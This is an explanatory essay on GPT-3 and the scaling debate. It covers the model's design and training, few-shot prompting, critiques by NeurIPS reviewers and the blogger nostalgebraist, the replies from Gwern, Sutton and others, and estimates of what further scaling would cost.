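# GPT-3 and the limits of scaling: did a larger model without new techniques show that gains would continue?

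## What was GPT-3, and how did it differ from GPT-2?

GPT-3 is a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. OpenAI, an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco, presented it in May 2020. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gives the technical account. The model had 175 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, which made it more than 100 times the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's model from the year before. In most other respects, the two models were alike.

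That combination started a long argument. Some researchers saw GPT-3 as an expensive enlargement of GPT-2 with no new technique, and they expected the gains from enlargement to run out. Others thought the important result was that enlargement had worked. Both camps use "scale" to refer collectively to the size of a model, the amount of text it is trained on, and the amount of computation used in training. "Scaling" means increasing them.

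### Predicting the next token

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and on average it covers about 0.7 of a word. GPT-3 used the same vocabulary of 50,257 tokens as GPT-2.

The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates the idea with the opening "So long and thanks for". Its imaginary model has a vocabulary of only four words, for simplicity, and gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, the program picks one of these words at random, weighted by probability, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text.

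The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which training adjusts to improve the predictions. At each position in the training text, the program compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next, then adjusts all the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next token.

The loss measures the model's error. At a single position, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. If the text continues with "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it continues with "that", the loss is −ln 0.08, or about 2.53. Complete certainty in the correct token would give a loss of zero. A model's loss on a body of text is the average over all positions, which for these two would be about 1.67.

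Researchers often quote perplexity instead, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Here it is about 5.3, so the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among about five equally likely tokens. The loss is also called "log-perplexity". Small changes in loss are easy to underrate, since a fall of 0.1 lowers perplexity by about a tenth, whatever the starting value.

This kind of training, on a large and general body of text, is called pretraining. In 2020 the usual next step was fine-tuning, which means training the model further on labeled examples of one task, such as film reviews tagged "positive" or "negative". Each task typically needed its own set of thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples. Researchers then compared the results on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of problems with known answers.

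GPT-3, as OpenAI first described it in its 2020 paper, was purely a predictor of text, not a chatbot. It had no post-training, the usual name for everything done after pretraining. Jurafsky and Martin list two stages that now follow pretraining: instruction tuning, which trains a model on requests paired with good responses, and preference alignment, which trains it towards the responses that people prefer.

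The last basic quantity is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Brown and colleagues estimate it by counting six operations per parameter for each token the model processes. Two of these are a multiplication and an addition to process the token, and about four more go into working out how to adjust the parameter. For GPT-3, that is 6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens, or a little over 3.1 × 10²³ operations. Training compute is usually given in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations, the number a machine performs in a day at 10¹⁵ operations a second. Training GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days.

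### What OpenAI changed and what it kept

The figures for GPT-2 come mostly from Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced it.

| | GPT-2 (2019) | GPT-3 (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.5 billion | 175 billion |
| Layers | 48 | 96 |
| Width (numbers representing each token within the network) | 1,600 | 12,288 |
| Training text | 40 GB of web pages | 300 billion tokens of web pages, books and Wikipedia |
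| Training compute | tens of petaflop/s-days | 3,640 petaflop/s-days |
| Context length | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
| Attention | dense in every layer | dense and sparse layers alternate |

In most rows, the only change from GPT-2 to GPT-3 is a larger number. The context length, the amount of text the model can take into account at once, doubled. Only the bottom row shows a real change in architecture.

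Both models are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer processes text through a stack of layers, and in each layer an operation called attention uses information from earlier tokens to interpret the current one. With dense attention, each token can draw on every earlier token in the context. Long texts therefore require much more computation, because the number of pairs of tokens grows with the square of the length. In GPT-3, every other layer instead uses sparse attention, a pattern OpenAI took from the earlier Sparse Transformer, which limits each token to a band of nearby tokens. This saves computation, but attention was already a small part of the total. Brown and colleagues leave it out of their compute estimates because it typically accounts for less than 10%. GPT-3 otherwise has the same architecture as GPT-2, including how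 the initial parameters are set and how text is split into tokens.

The training text changed more than the network did. For GPT-2, Radford and colleagues wanted pages that some human had found worthwhile, so they collected pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three "karma" points. After cleaning, they had about eight million documents, which they named WebText. They removed Wikipedia, since many benchmarks draw on it, and filtered out non-English pages.

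That was far too little text for GPT-3. Brown and colleagues started with 45 terabytes of compressed text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Much of the archive is junk, so they trained a classifier to recognize pages like those in WebText, favored those pages, and removed near-duplicates, which left 570 gigabytes. They added a larger version of WebText, two collections of books, and English Wikipedia. Training covered Wikipedia 3.4 times but less than half of the filtered Common Crawl, because the team accepted a little repetition in exchange for better text. About 7% of the words were in languages other than English.

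Comparing GPT-2 with GPT-3 does not isolate the effect of model size, because GPT-3 was also trained on more text and a different mix of text. The smaller models that Brown and colleagues trained alongside GPT-3 provide a cleaner test.

### Prompts in place of fine-tuning

Brown and colleagues did not fine-tune GPT-3 for any task. They gave it each task as text to continue, the method now known as prompting. A prompt for translation might look like this:

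```
Translate English to French.
bread = pain
dog = chien
apple =
```

As always, the model is predicting the next token. If it has learned enough French from its training text, and if the pattern in the lines above affects its predictions in the right way, "pomme" will be the most likely continuation. The model's parameters don't change, so it retains nothing from the examples once the prompt is removed.

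This is a few-shot prompt because it includes two worked examples. With only the "bread" line as an example, it would be one-shot, and with only the instruction, it would be zero-shot. Brown and colleagues usually included 10 to 100 examples, as many as would fit in 2,048 tokens, which is one reason the longer context was useful.

Examples in a prompt can clarify what an instruction leaves unclear. The LAMBADA benchmark, for instance, consists of passages with the final word missing. Nothing in a passage indicates that it must end after one word, so a plain language model spreads its probability over many longer continuations. Brown and colleagues recast the task as filling in a blank and put several completed examples in the prompt, which showed that the answer was a single word.

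Brown and colleagues call this in-context learning, though they admit that the word "learning" may be an overstatement. The examples might teach the model something new, or they might only help it recognize a task it had already seen in its training text. They suspect that the answer varies by task, since a few dozen sentence pairs are not enough to teach a model French, but the examples could well teach it to unscramble letters according to an arbitrary rule.

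Radford and colleagues had already used prompts like these with GPT-2. They tested it on translation by giving it pairs of English and French sentences joined by an equals sign, much as in the prompt above, and on factual questions by putting sample questions and answers first. For summaries, they added "TL;DR:" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") to the end of a news article and let the model continue the text. Without that hint, GPT-2's combined score on the standard measures of summary quality fell by 6.4 points.

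The GPT-2 paper described all of these tests as zero-shot because the model was not trained on the tasks. The translation and question-answering prompts were few-shot by the GPT-3 paper's definitions. Brown and colleagues note that the older usage was ambiguous, and their list of contributions credits Alec Radford, the first author of the GPT-2 paper, with first demonstrating that language models can do few-shot learning.

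GPT-2 lacked competence. On a reading-comprehension test, it matched or beat three of four baseline systems that had trained on more than 127,000 examples. But it answered only 4.1% of the factual questions correctly, its summaries barely beat three sentences picked at random from the article, and its translations into French were slightly worse than replacing each word using a bilingual word list. Radford and colleagues called the results suggestive as research but far from usable in practice.

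### Eight models, dozens of tasks

GPT-2's scores had risen with size across the four versions that Radford and colleagues trained. Separate work had found that loss falls smoothly as models grow. Brown and colleagues tested whether the ability to pick up a task from a prompt would also improve with size.

OpenAI trained eight models, with 125 million, 350 million, 760 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion, 6.7 billion, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters. Strictly, "GPT-3" is the name of the largest. All eight had the same context length and trained on 300 billion tokens from the same mixture. Comparing them with each other therefore avoids the main difficulty in comparing GPT-3 with GPT-2, which is that those two differ in context length and training data as well as size.

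Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, and every model was trained on the same number of tokens, so the largest took about 1,400 times as much compute as the smallest. The paper's graphs of scores against model size are therefore also graphs of scores against compute, and they don't show how more text would have affected the scores. The sizes are also unevenly spaced. Among the seven smaller models, each is about two or three times as large as the one before, while GPT-3 itself is more than thirteen times as large as the next largest.

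The team tested each model on more than two dozen existing datasets, using zero-, one- and few-shot prompts. The datasets covered factual questions, translation, reading comprehension, common sense and whether one sentence follows from another. On multiple-choice questions, the researchers computed the probability the model gave each possible answer, usually adjusted for length, and counted the most probable as its choice. On open questions and translation, they had the model generate an answer and compared it with the reference.

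The researchers also made up some tasks, because a task that rarely appears on the web is a better test of whether a model can adapt on the spot. These included arithmetic with numbers of up to five digits, unscrambling words, and using an invented word in a sentence after reading its definition. In another experiment, groups of about 80 people tried to distinguish news articles written by the models from articles written by journalists.

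Because GPT-3 was trained on text from the web, its training data may have included the questions and answers used to test it. The researchers had tried to delete such overlaps, but a bug in their filter left some in, and by the time they found it, training the model again would have cost too much. Instead, they rescored each benchmark using only the items that shared no long run of words with the training text. Most scores hardly changed. They marked two sets of results as doubtful, one on everyday physical reasoning and one on working out what a pronoun refers to, and dropped several language-modeling benchmarks that the training text contained almost in full.

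The main finding of "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" was that larger models did much better from prompts alone, improving fairly smoothly with size on most tasks. At its best, GPT-3 rivaled systems that other researchers had fine-tuned for the task. Larger models also tended to benefit more from examples in the prompt.

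## What did critics mean when they said GPT-3 had no new techniques?

Critics who said GPT-3 had no new techniques could mean several things: that OpenAI had reused an old architecture, that few-shot prompting dated from GPT-2, that the paper compared a huge model with much smaller ones, that it reported scores without explaining them, or that many researchers had expected the result anyway. Each can be true without the others, and hardly anyone held all of them.

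Most of the argument is in a blog post and a set of conference reviews, both from 2020. The post, "GPT-3: a disappointing paper", is by nostalgebraist (2020), a pseudonymous blogger with experience in machine learning who ran a Tumblr bot built on GPT-2. He wrote it immediately after Brown and colleagues' paper came out, and it drew a long and sometimes heated discussion on LessWrong, an online forum where AI is a frequent topic. The reviews are from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, which published four anonymous reviews of the paper and a meta-review giving the reasons for accepting it.

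### The architecture was old

Nobody disputed this claim. Nostalgebraist wrote that GPT-3 was "just a bigger GPT-2". His evidence came from OpenAI's own survey of earlier work, in which Brown and colleagues list increasingly large transformers: 213 million parameters in the original design, then 300 million, 1.5 billion (GPT-2), 8 billion, 11 billion and 17 billion. He thought GPT-2 had been a real advance because it showed people what much larger transformers could do, but by 2020 they already knew. He thought the new model deserved the name "GPT-3" no more than the three large models other groups had built since GPT-2.

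Admirers described the model in the same way. In July 2020 the philosophy site Daily Nous published a set of short essays, *Philosophers On GPT-3 (updated with replies by GPT-3)*. David Chalmers, a philosopher at New York University, wrote that GPT-3 "contains no major new technology", but also called it one of the most interesting and important AI systems ever produced. Amanda Askell, who worked at OpenAI and co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, called it an experiment in scaling up algorithms from the previous few years.

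OpenAI also deliberately left out new techniques. Brown and colleagues call the algorithmic innovation in language models over the previous two years "enormous" and give several examples, including bidirectional models, which use the text after a gap as well as the text before it. They omitted these partly to keep a very large implementation simple, and thought that adding them would very likely raise GPT-3's scores.

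"No new techniques" has to mean no new techniques for learning, because building the model took a lot of engineering. To train it without running out of memory, the team split the layers and the individual matrix multiplications across many processors, and one member wrote faster low-level code for those processors. Reviewer 1 thought it important to stress how much work went into something that looked simple.

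### GPT-2 had already used prompts with examples

Reviewer 2 called the few-shot method impressive "although not novel per se", since GPT-2 had used the same mechanism. Brown and colleagues agree that their use of in-context learning is similar to that in the GPT-2 paper, which had reported much more limited results and no systematic study. Their contribution was to vary the number of examples and the size of the model across dozens of tasks.

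Reviewer 1 nevertheless called it "definitely novel" that a very big network could perform a language task without any fine-tuning. Taken literally, that is wrong, because GPT-2 had already translated sentences and answered questions without fine-tuning, though badly. On CoQA, a reading-comprehension test scored out of 100, GPT-2 reached 55, while GPT-3 reached 81.5 with no worked examples and 85 with several. The meta-review places the novelty in GPT-3's strong results on a wide range of tasks from few examples or none.

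Some of these gains also came partly from the training text. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, GPT-2 scored 4.1% and GPT-3 scored 29.9%, both with sample questions and answers in the prompt. But only GPT-3's training text included Wikipedia, and answering these questions tends to require small details found there.

Nostalgebraist also questioned whether the models were learning anything from the examples. He thought it would matter a great deal if GPT-3 could pick up tasks on the fly, as a person does, and was puzzled that OpenAI had done so little to show it. The paper has many graphs of scores against model size but, by his count, only two against the number of examples in the prompt. In one, scores on a set of language-understanding tests called SuperGLUE rise from zero examples to one and then stay fairly flat. In the other, larger models gain more from extra examples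 on a task of removing stray symbols from a word. He found the second graph more impressive but thought it showed little about language understanding in general.

He objected most to the arithmetic tests, in which OpenAI put 50 solved problems in the prompt. If the model had already learned addition from its training text, it should need only an example or two to recognize the task, and the fiftieth should give it almost no new information. If it was instead working out the rules of an unfamiliar system from the examples alone, that would be a remarkable ability for a language model, but ordinary addition would be a strange way to test it, since addition is all over the web. In the comments, he proposed distinguishing the two by giving the model made-up arithmetics, in which the plus sign means something else, and seeing whether it does about as well as on real arithmetic.

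Several commenters thought the second explanation was already more likely. One pointed out that arithmetic scores rose sharply between zero-shot and few-shot prompts although the parameters stayed the same, so the improvement must have come from something that happened while the model processed the prompt. But the examples might only have made clear what kind of answer was wanted, as they did on LAMBADA, the test of guessing a passage's last word, which weakens that inference. Another commenter, dxu, observed that many people would also fail to work out an invented operation from a few examples, so a failure on the proposed test wouldn't show that GPT-3 lacked general reasoning.

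Nostalgebraist found one experiment most remarkable, though OpenAI treated it as minor. The researchers gave GPT-3 the definition of an invented word, such as "farduddle" (to jump up and down really fast), and asked for a sentence using it. By his account, GPT-3 succeeded all six times they tried this. Linguists study the same skill in children, and earlier language models had struggled with it. He couldn't see why OpenAI had not repeated the experiment on a larger sample and across model sizes, as it had done for some 40 tasks that interested him less.

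### The comparisons were unequal

Reviewer 4 called GPT-3's improvements "not that surprising" because they came mainly from more data, parameters and computing power. The reviewer therefore considered it unfair to compare the model with much smaller ones, and thought the improvements might not be the paper's main contribution.

How much this objection matters depends on the purpose of the comparison. If OpenAI had wanted to show that its design beat rival designs at equal cost, the objection would be decisive, and the evidence suggests the rival designs were better. In a later comment, nostalgebraist estimated that a GPT-style model needs roughly 100 times as many parameters to match models like BERT and T5, two Google systems that learn by filling in missing text. That is a rule of thumb, and it compares a prompted GPT-3 with fine-tuned rivals. But if the purpose is to find out the effect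 of size, the models have to differ in size, and OpenAI trained its eight models on the same text with the same method.

The competing models also had an advantage, since they had been fine-tuned, often on thousands of labeled examples of the task being tested, while GPT-3 usually saw between 10 and 100 in its prompt. The results were mixed. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 answered 71.2% correctly, compared with 60.5% for the best fine-tuned version of T5 that, like GPT-3, had to answer without looking anything up. On Natural Questions, the same T5 model scored 36.6% and GPT-3 scored 29.9%.

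One result in the paper counts against the idea that size explains nearly everything. Using fill-in-the-blank prompts, Brown and colleagues beat the LAMBADA record, held by a model with 17 billion parameters, with a model of only 2.7 billion. The same prompts made GPT-3 itself 10% better but made their smallest model almost 20% worse. So the way the task was posed mattered a good deal, but only a large enough model could benefit from it.

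### The paper measured more than it explained

Reviewer 4 wrote that "there is a lack of scientific contributions and insights" and asked what the paper offered the field apart from empirical observations. The reviewer wanted to know which linguistic abilities the larger model had gained for each task, and whether better text prediction also brings numerical reasoning, causal inference or coherence over long passages. The paper contained only a few examples that bore on these questions. The meta-review also described the scientific insights as limited and the contribution as "largely engineering", and it listed as a limitation that hardly anyone else could afford to repeat the work.

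Nostalgebraist thought OpenAI had chosen the wrong thing to measure. GPT-2 had impressed him as a general model of language, and he saw its scores on standard tests as a display of skill, like an artist painting with the wrong hand. The GPT-3 paper seemed to him to treat those scores as the goal, which reminded him of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

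This criticism is largely correct, though it seems to hold the paper to a standard that few experimental papers meet. OpenAI documented that scores rose with size but said little about why. Reviewer 1 replied that training a series of smaller models and tracking how performance changed was itself an effort to understand the system. Reviewer 3 thought the results were useful even without an explanation, because either of two possibilities would give researchers work to do. Large transformers could reach a surprising level of reasoning by "crunching data", or they could not and the field's tests were too easy.

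Despite these objections, the critics did not recommend rejection. Reviewer 4 thought the paper was worth accepting as an empirical study backed by a huge engineering effort, and the meta-review recommended accepting it for its strong experimental findings and thorough analysis.

### Larger models were already known to do better

Radford and colleagues reported in 2019 that performance improved steadily with model size across tasks, and other groups then built larger transformers and saw further gains before GPT-3. In nostalgebraist's view, GPT-3 continued this trend.

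In the most popular reply on LessWrong, Daniel Kokotajlo accepted this but drew the opposite conclusion. Kokotajlo, who later became known for his AI forecasts, read the GPT-2 paper as predicting that scaling up the same architecture would bring more impressive and more general abilities. "Now they've confirmed that prediction", he wrote. The GPT-2 paper only speculates that a language model with enough capacity will begin to learn tasks from ordinary text, and it makes no forecast for a model 100 times larger. But Brown and colleagues credit two members of their team, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, with predicting that a giant language model would show continued gains.

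The commenter dxu asked what nostalgebraist would have predicted for a model with 175 billion parameters before seeing the results. Without such a prediction, dxu argued, calling the outcome unsurprising was hindsight. Nostalgebraist answered that he would have expected better prediction of text, better scores on most tasks, and a large remaining gap between prompting and fine-tuning, all of which happened. Dxu thought this was too vague to count for much, since nobody had said in advance what the curves for particular tests would look like. The two then disagreed about how to read those curves.

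By this stage the disagreement was mostly over how much it matters when a result confirms a prediction. nostalgebraist himself described the GPT-3 result as confirming an "already familiar, though previously untested, prediction". Another commenter had already heard that transformers could be scaled up, but "deep down" had suspected some catch. GPT-3 raised this person's confidence that language models could be scaled up from 60% to about 90%, a sixfold increase in the odds, from 3:2 to 9:1. So people can learn a lot from a result they expected, if they weren't already sure of it. The same commenter's confidence that some form of transformative AI was less than five years away rose only from about 20% to 30%.

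The NeurIPS award committee found GPT-3's results surprising. The GPT-3 paper was one of three to win a best paper award at the conference, which had accepted 1,898 of 9,467 submissions, according to a NeurIPS press release (2020). The committee's five researchers started from the 30 papers with the highest review scores and asked, among other things, whether each was creative and unexpected and whether it was reproducible, according to *Announcing the NeurIPS 2020 award recipients* (NeurIPS, 2020). They called it "a very surprising result" that a language model, once scaled up far enough, could compete on many problems without additional training. The reviewers were reacting to a larger model scoring higher, which was easy to predict, while the committee was reacting to how close it came to fine-tuned systems from a prompt alone, which was much less predictable.

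### What nostalgebraist withdrew

In a later review of his own post, nostalgebraist thought it had held up well but took back several points. He no longer cared whether the model deserved its name, and regretted mixing that complaint with serious ones. He had called the work "about the least interesting transformer paper one can imagine in 2020", and now considered that wrong even as hyperbole. The jump in size was larger than any before it, and he thought it was valuable to know what happened as a result, even if the answer was "nothing especially novel". He still believed that large transformers are fundamentally like small ones, but in 2020 he had wrongly treated this as settled among researchers.

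He had also failed to see that OpenAI meant few-shot prompting for practical use. He had thought it was a demonstration, a way to probe what a model knows, and assumed that nobody would use it for practical work when a few days spent preparing labeled data would give better results. He was "blindsided" when OpenAI released a service that let developers use GPT-3 through prompts.

He kept two criticisms. He thought describing few-shot prompting as a kind of learning had caused a lot of confusion, and that evidence since 2020 had strengthened the case against that description. He also thought the paper had undersold the model by spending most of its length on matching what BERT could already do and very little on things no earlier system had managed.

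### "Not novel" and "will soon stop working"

Whether GPT-3 contained new techniques has no direct bearing on whether a still larger model would be better, because old and new methods alike can keep producing gains for years or stall immediately. In 2020 people often confused the two questions, but few of the critics quoted here did.

Reviewer 4, the harshest of the four on novelty, asked whether improvements would continue at the same rate if OpenAI multiplied the model's 175 billion parameters by 1,000. The reviewer also asked whether adding examples to the prompt might stop helping at around 100. In its reply, which NeurIPS published, OpenAI said it had seen no significant deviation from the trend across eight orders of magnitude, a 100-million-fold range. "We expect an eventual plateau", it wrote, but it had no evidence yet of where that would come.

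The people who built GPT-3 were more direct about the limits of scaling in their paper than in their reply. Brown and colleagues write that scaling up pure text prediction will probably hit limits, and might already be doing so, and that a different approach will probably have to supplement it. Their suggestions include learning goals from human feedback and training on images.

The clearest claim that scaling was already failing predates GPT-3, so it was not a criticism of that model's novelty. Bisk and colleagues, whom the GPT-3 paper quotes, found that doubling the size of the largest models improved the LAMBADA record by only 1.5%, and concluded that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". OpenAI responded with GPT-3's score on the same test, which was 8 points above the record even without examples in the prompt.

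Chalmers accepted the first claim and came close to denying the second. He expected language models to have in-principle limits, perhaps in perception and action, and he expected disillusionment to follow the excitement. But he wrote in the collection by Zimmermann and colleagues that what mattered about GPT-3 was "where it is going". Given the progress from GPT-2, he would not guess what GPT-4 might do.

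Nostalgebraist's view was more mixed. He accepted that larger models would keep getting better at predicting text, a smooth trend that GPT-3 had continued. But on many tests, few-shot scores looked to him nearly flat by 175 billion parameters and unlikely ever to catch up with fine-tuning. He thought that if transformers were to play a part in human-level AI, people would need a better way than prompting to draw out what the models had already learned.

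## Why did others think the absence of new techniques was the important result?

If OpenAI had redesigned the network as well as enlarging it, nobody could have said how much of GPT-3's improvement came from its size. On this view, the result was informative because of the lack of novelty that critics complained about. The commenter dxu made a similar point under nostalgebraist's post, accusing him of confusing how useful a result is with how informative it is. BERT had introduced a better way to train language models, so its value was immediately obvious. The GPT-3 paper tested an existing method at a size nobody had tried, and dxu cared about what the scores implied for even larger models.

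Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who was working at Tesla when the paper appeared, later described it as the moment the field flipped. He recalled in 2024 that a computer ten times as large would have been of little use to him around 2011, because the field lacked ideas. After GPT-3, he said, better algorithms were "a bonus, not a necessity", although he added "possibly not forever".

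Others thought the absence of new techniques was important because it meant OpenAI had changed only the model's size. The model had improved as forecast, so they saw reason to expect further improvement from the next increase in size.

### Testing the argument

The claim about size is only roughly true of GPT-2 and GPT-3, but it holds well for the eight models that OpenAI trained the same way. However, those eight only show how size affects one design. They can't show whether a larger model was the best use of the money, or whether a better design would have gained even more.

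GPT-3 improved "as forecast" if improvement means lower loss. OpenAI researchers had fitted a curve to the loss of smaller models, and GPT-3's loss fell close to that curve. For abilities, the forecast was only that larger models would do better.

The last step is the weakest. Suppose that someone in early 2020 gave equal odds to three possibilities: gains stop before GPT-3's size, they stop between there and 10 trillion parameters, or they continue past 10 trillion. GPT-3 rules out the first. The other two remain equally likely, because both are consistent with its gains, so confidence that gains will continue past 10 trillion rises from 33% to 50%. That is a real increase, but anyone who wants to be much more confident needs some reason to think that the trend has a cause that will keep operating, and two essays offered such a reason.

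### "The Bitter Lesson"

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) from 70 years of AI research that general methods that take advantage of computation work best in the end, "and by a large margin". Researchers tend to work as if they will always have the same amount of computing power, so they build in their own knowledge of the problem, which helps for a while and then stops helping. Meanwhile computation gets cheaper, and somebody overtakes them with a simpler method that uses far more of it.

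His examples come from four fields. In chess, the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go about 20 years later, with search and self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract, starting with a competition in the 1970s. In computer vision, researchers first wrote programs to look for edges and other hand-chosen features, then replaced them with neural networks that learn their own features.

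GPT-3 looks like a fifth example, and many people took it as one. It doesn't fit perfectly, because Sutton wanted systems that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", and GPT-3 learned from an enormous amount of human writing. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that large language models are a dead end.

The essay also gives less support to "no new techniques needed" than its admirers sometimes suggest. Self-play, convolutional networks and the statistical models used for speech all kept improving with more computation, but each was once a new technique that somebody had to invent. Sutton also picked his cases after the fact, and he doesn't discuss general methods that received more computation and still failed. So the history is a good reason to prefer methods that scale, but it can't show whether a particular method, such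 as next-token prediction with transformers, will keep scaling.

### The scaling hypothesis, strong and weak

The best-known case for GPT-3's importance is *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), by the independent writer Gwern Branwen. The essay distinguishes two versions of the hypothesis.

The strong version starts from an architecture that, like the brain, works in much the same way on every kind of problem. Researchers can then "simply train ever larger" networks on varied data, and more sophisticated behavior will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on so many tasks. On this view, powerful networks are just enlarged weak ones, much as a human brain resembles an enlarged primate brain. This still requires one good idea, the scalable architecture, but Gwern thought the field already had it.

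He attributed the weak version to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. On this version, researchers have to find the right algorithms one by one, roughly one for each function of a mammal's brain, such as memory or exploration, and each will then improve with size. No special ingredient separates humans from rats, so once somebody has built a rat-level system, researchers can reach human level by scaling it up. Computing power still matters a great deal, but mostly because it helps researchers find the algorithms.

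GPT-3 bears on the choice between these because of what it could do without anyone having designed it in. OpenAI built no component for picking up a task from examples, yet the larger models were much better at it. If abilities arrive like this, there is less need to invent them one at a time. (How much the models really learn from a prompt is the matter nostalgebraist disputed, so this evidence is weaker than it looks at first.)

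Gwern also argued that GPT-3's old methods were a reason to expect further gains. He called its design "magnificently obsolete". The model read text in only one direction, couldn't process images or video, could take in only a short passage at a time, and split numbers into tokens so awkwardly that adding commas noticeably improved its five-digit addition. If something this crude worked so well, researchers could improve on it both by making it larger and, separately, by fixing its known faults. I find this the best part of the essay because it doesn't depend on the scaling curve continuing forever.

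The account of DeepMind's beliefs was an outsider's inference from the laboratory's published work, and it soon became outdated. Two years later, Gwern wrote in a comment on Andy Jones's essay *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020) that DeepMind and Google Brain, Google's other AI group, had both "moved enormously towards scaling".

### An advocate who had expected the curves to bend

Gwern had not expected GPT-3 to work as well as it did. Before it appeared, he thought the gains were already starting to shrink, and that by about 100 billion parameters it might be hard to justify scaling further. GPT-3 was nearly twice that size, and its loss still followed the trend.

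Gwern's reason came from the large transformers that other groups had built since GPT-2, including Google's T5 and Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG. He had thought they showed that the gains from the method were running out. Nostalgebraist had cited some of the same models as proof that everyone already knew larger transformers were better. The evidence before GPT-3 was open to both readings, so it is hard to maintain that the result was obvious in advance.

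Gwern concluded from his mistake that it would be possible and useful to build models with trillions of parameters. Judging by eye from the graphs, he expected several benchmarks to be solved by the time models reached 10 trillion parameters, including WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to.

### Who had made predictions?

The essay's angriest passage is about experts who dismiss scaling. Gwern describes a "voice of authority" that calmly explains why nothing much will happen, distrusts lines on graphs, and "does not issue any numerical predictions (which could be falsified)". He asked skeptics what score on which task would change their minds. In December 2020 he added that almost no researcher would say publicly what a model with one, ten or a hundred trillion parameters could do.

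The charge is fair to a point, but it also applies to Gwern's own side. He asks in the essay whether anyone had predicted, with numbers, that GPT-3's abilities would appear where they did, and answers "Not that I know of". He estimates that up to a thousand times more compute would cut the loss by about another 30%, but admits that he doesn't know what abilities this would bring.

Nostalgebraist gave the critics' fullest answer a year later. In a draft that he wrote in July 2021 and published that November, nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, broke the enthusiasts' argument into four claims:

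1. Loss will keep falling as developers add compute and data, with no new ideas needed.
2. It could keep falling until only the true unpredictability of text is left.
3. A model that predicted text that well would have most human abilities.
4. Each affordable increase makes models smarter by enough to matter.

He accepted the first three claims and disputed the fourth. A model might eventually become as capable as a person but need 100 more tenfold increases to get there, so a smooth curve would be no guide to the next decade. The enthusiasts' evidence for the fourth claim was that GPT-3 seemed smarter than GPT-2, and he thought prompting was a poor way to test this. A larger model is better both at doing a task and at guessing from the prompt which task to do, and the score mixes the two. On most tasks GPT-3 did about as well as a fine-tuned version of BERT that was 500 times smaller. Either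 GPT-3 could do far more than its few-shot scores showed, or the extra size had added surprisingly little.

This objection is central because people never wanted a lower loss for its own sake. But it shows only that the evidence was inconclusive, not that the gains were small.

In the draft, nostalgebraist also predicted that larger models would be "highly impactful, but banal". They would automate the routine language work that people could almost imagine giving to GPT-3, but would not be smart in any way that GPT-3 was not. They would remain relatively weak at abstract reasoning, and little would come of it. These predictions aren't numerical, but they could be proved wrong, and the one about reasoning was. Later models became very good at reasoning, but their developers had also added new training methods by then, so the failed prediction doesn't show what size alone would have achieved.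 By the time he published the draft, nostalgebraist no longer fully endorsed everything in it.

### The unspent budget

People who make the main counter-argument accept that scaling worked but question how often anyone can afford to repeat it. GPT-2 had been very cheap. Jones priced computation at roughly $1,000 per petaflop/s-day, so GPT-2's tens of petaflop/s-days would have cost tens of thousands of dollars, less than a researcher's salary. OpenAI could multiply the compute by about 100 because a well-funded company could spend far more than that, but a company that has already raised its spending to its limit can't do so again.

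Jones and Gwern both put GPT-3's training cost at around $5 million. If computation gets no cheaper and methods no more efficient, three more hundredfold increases in compute would look like this:

| Compute relative to GPT-3 | Operations | Cost | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 × 10²³ | $5 million | |
| 100 | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | $500 million | a quarter of one $2 billion funding round for Waymo, the self-driving car company |
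| 10,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁷ | $50 billion | nearly twice the Manhattan Project, after inflation |
| 1,000,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁹ | $5 trillion | five Apollo programs, as a share of the economy |

A large company could easily pay for the first increase. The second would cost about half of what Jones estimated Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent each year on research and capital investment, and nobody could pay for the third.

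Efficiency does improve, and Gwern cites an estimate that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance halves every 16 months. At that rate, costs take almost nine years to fall by a factor of 100. GPT-3 came only about 15 months after GPT-2, long enough for costs to halve roughly once, so nearly all of the increase had to come from spending more. Three more jumps at the same pace would take less than four years, and falling costs would reduce the price of the last one from $5 trillion to about $700 billion. This is also a problem for anyone who relies on Sutton here, because his lesson depends on computation getting cheaper, which happens much more slowly than budgets grew between GPT-2 and GPT-3.

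Gwern guessed that matching human performance at predicting text would take about 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute, which would have cost on the order of $10 trillion in 2020 and might cost $1 billion by 2038. He called this an irresponsible extrapolation. If the compute used in the largest projects instead kept doubling every 3.4 months, as it had in the 2010s, a project would reach that amount in about 2027, but he said forecasts like this were a good reason to expect the doubling to stop.

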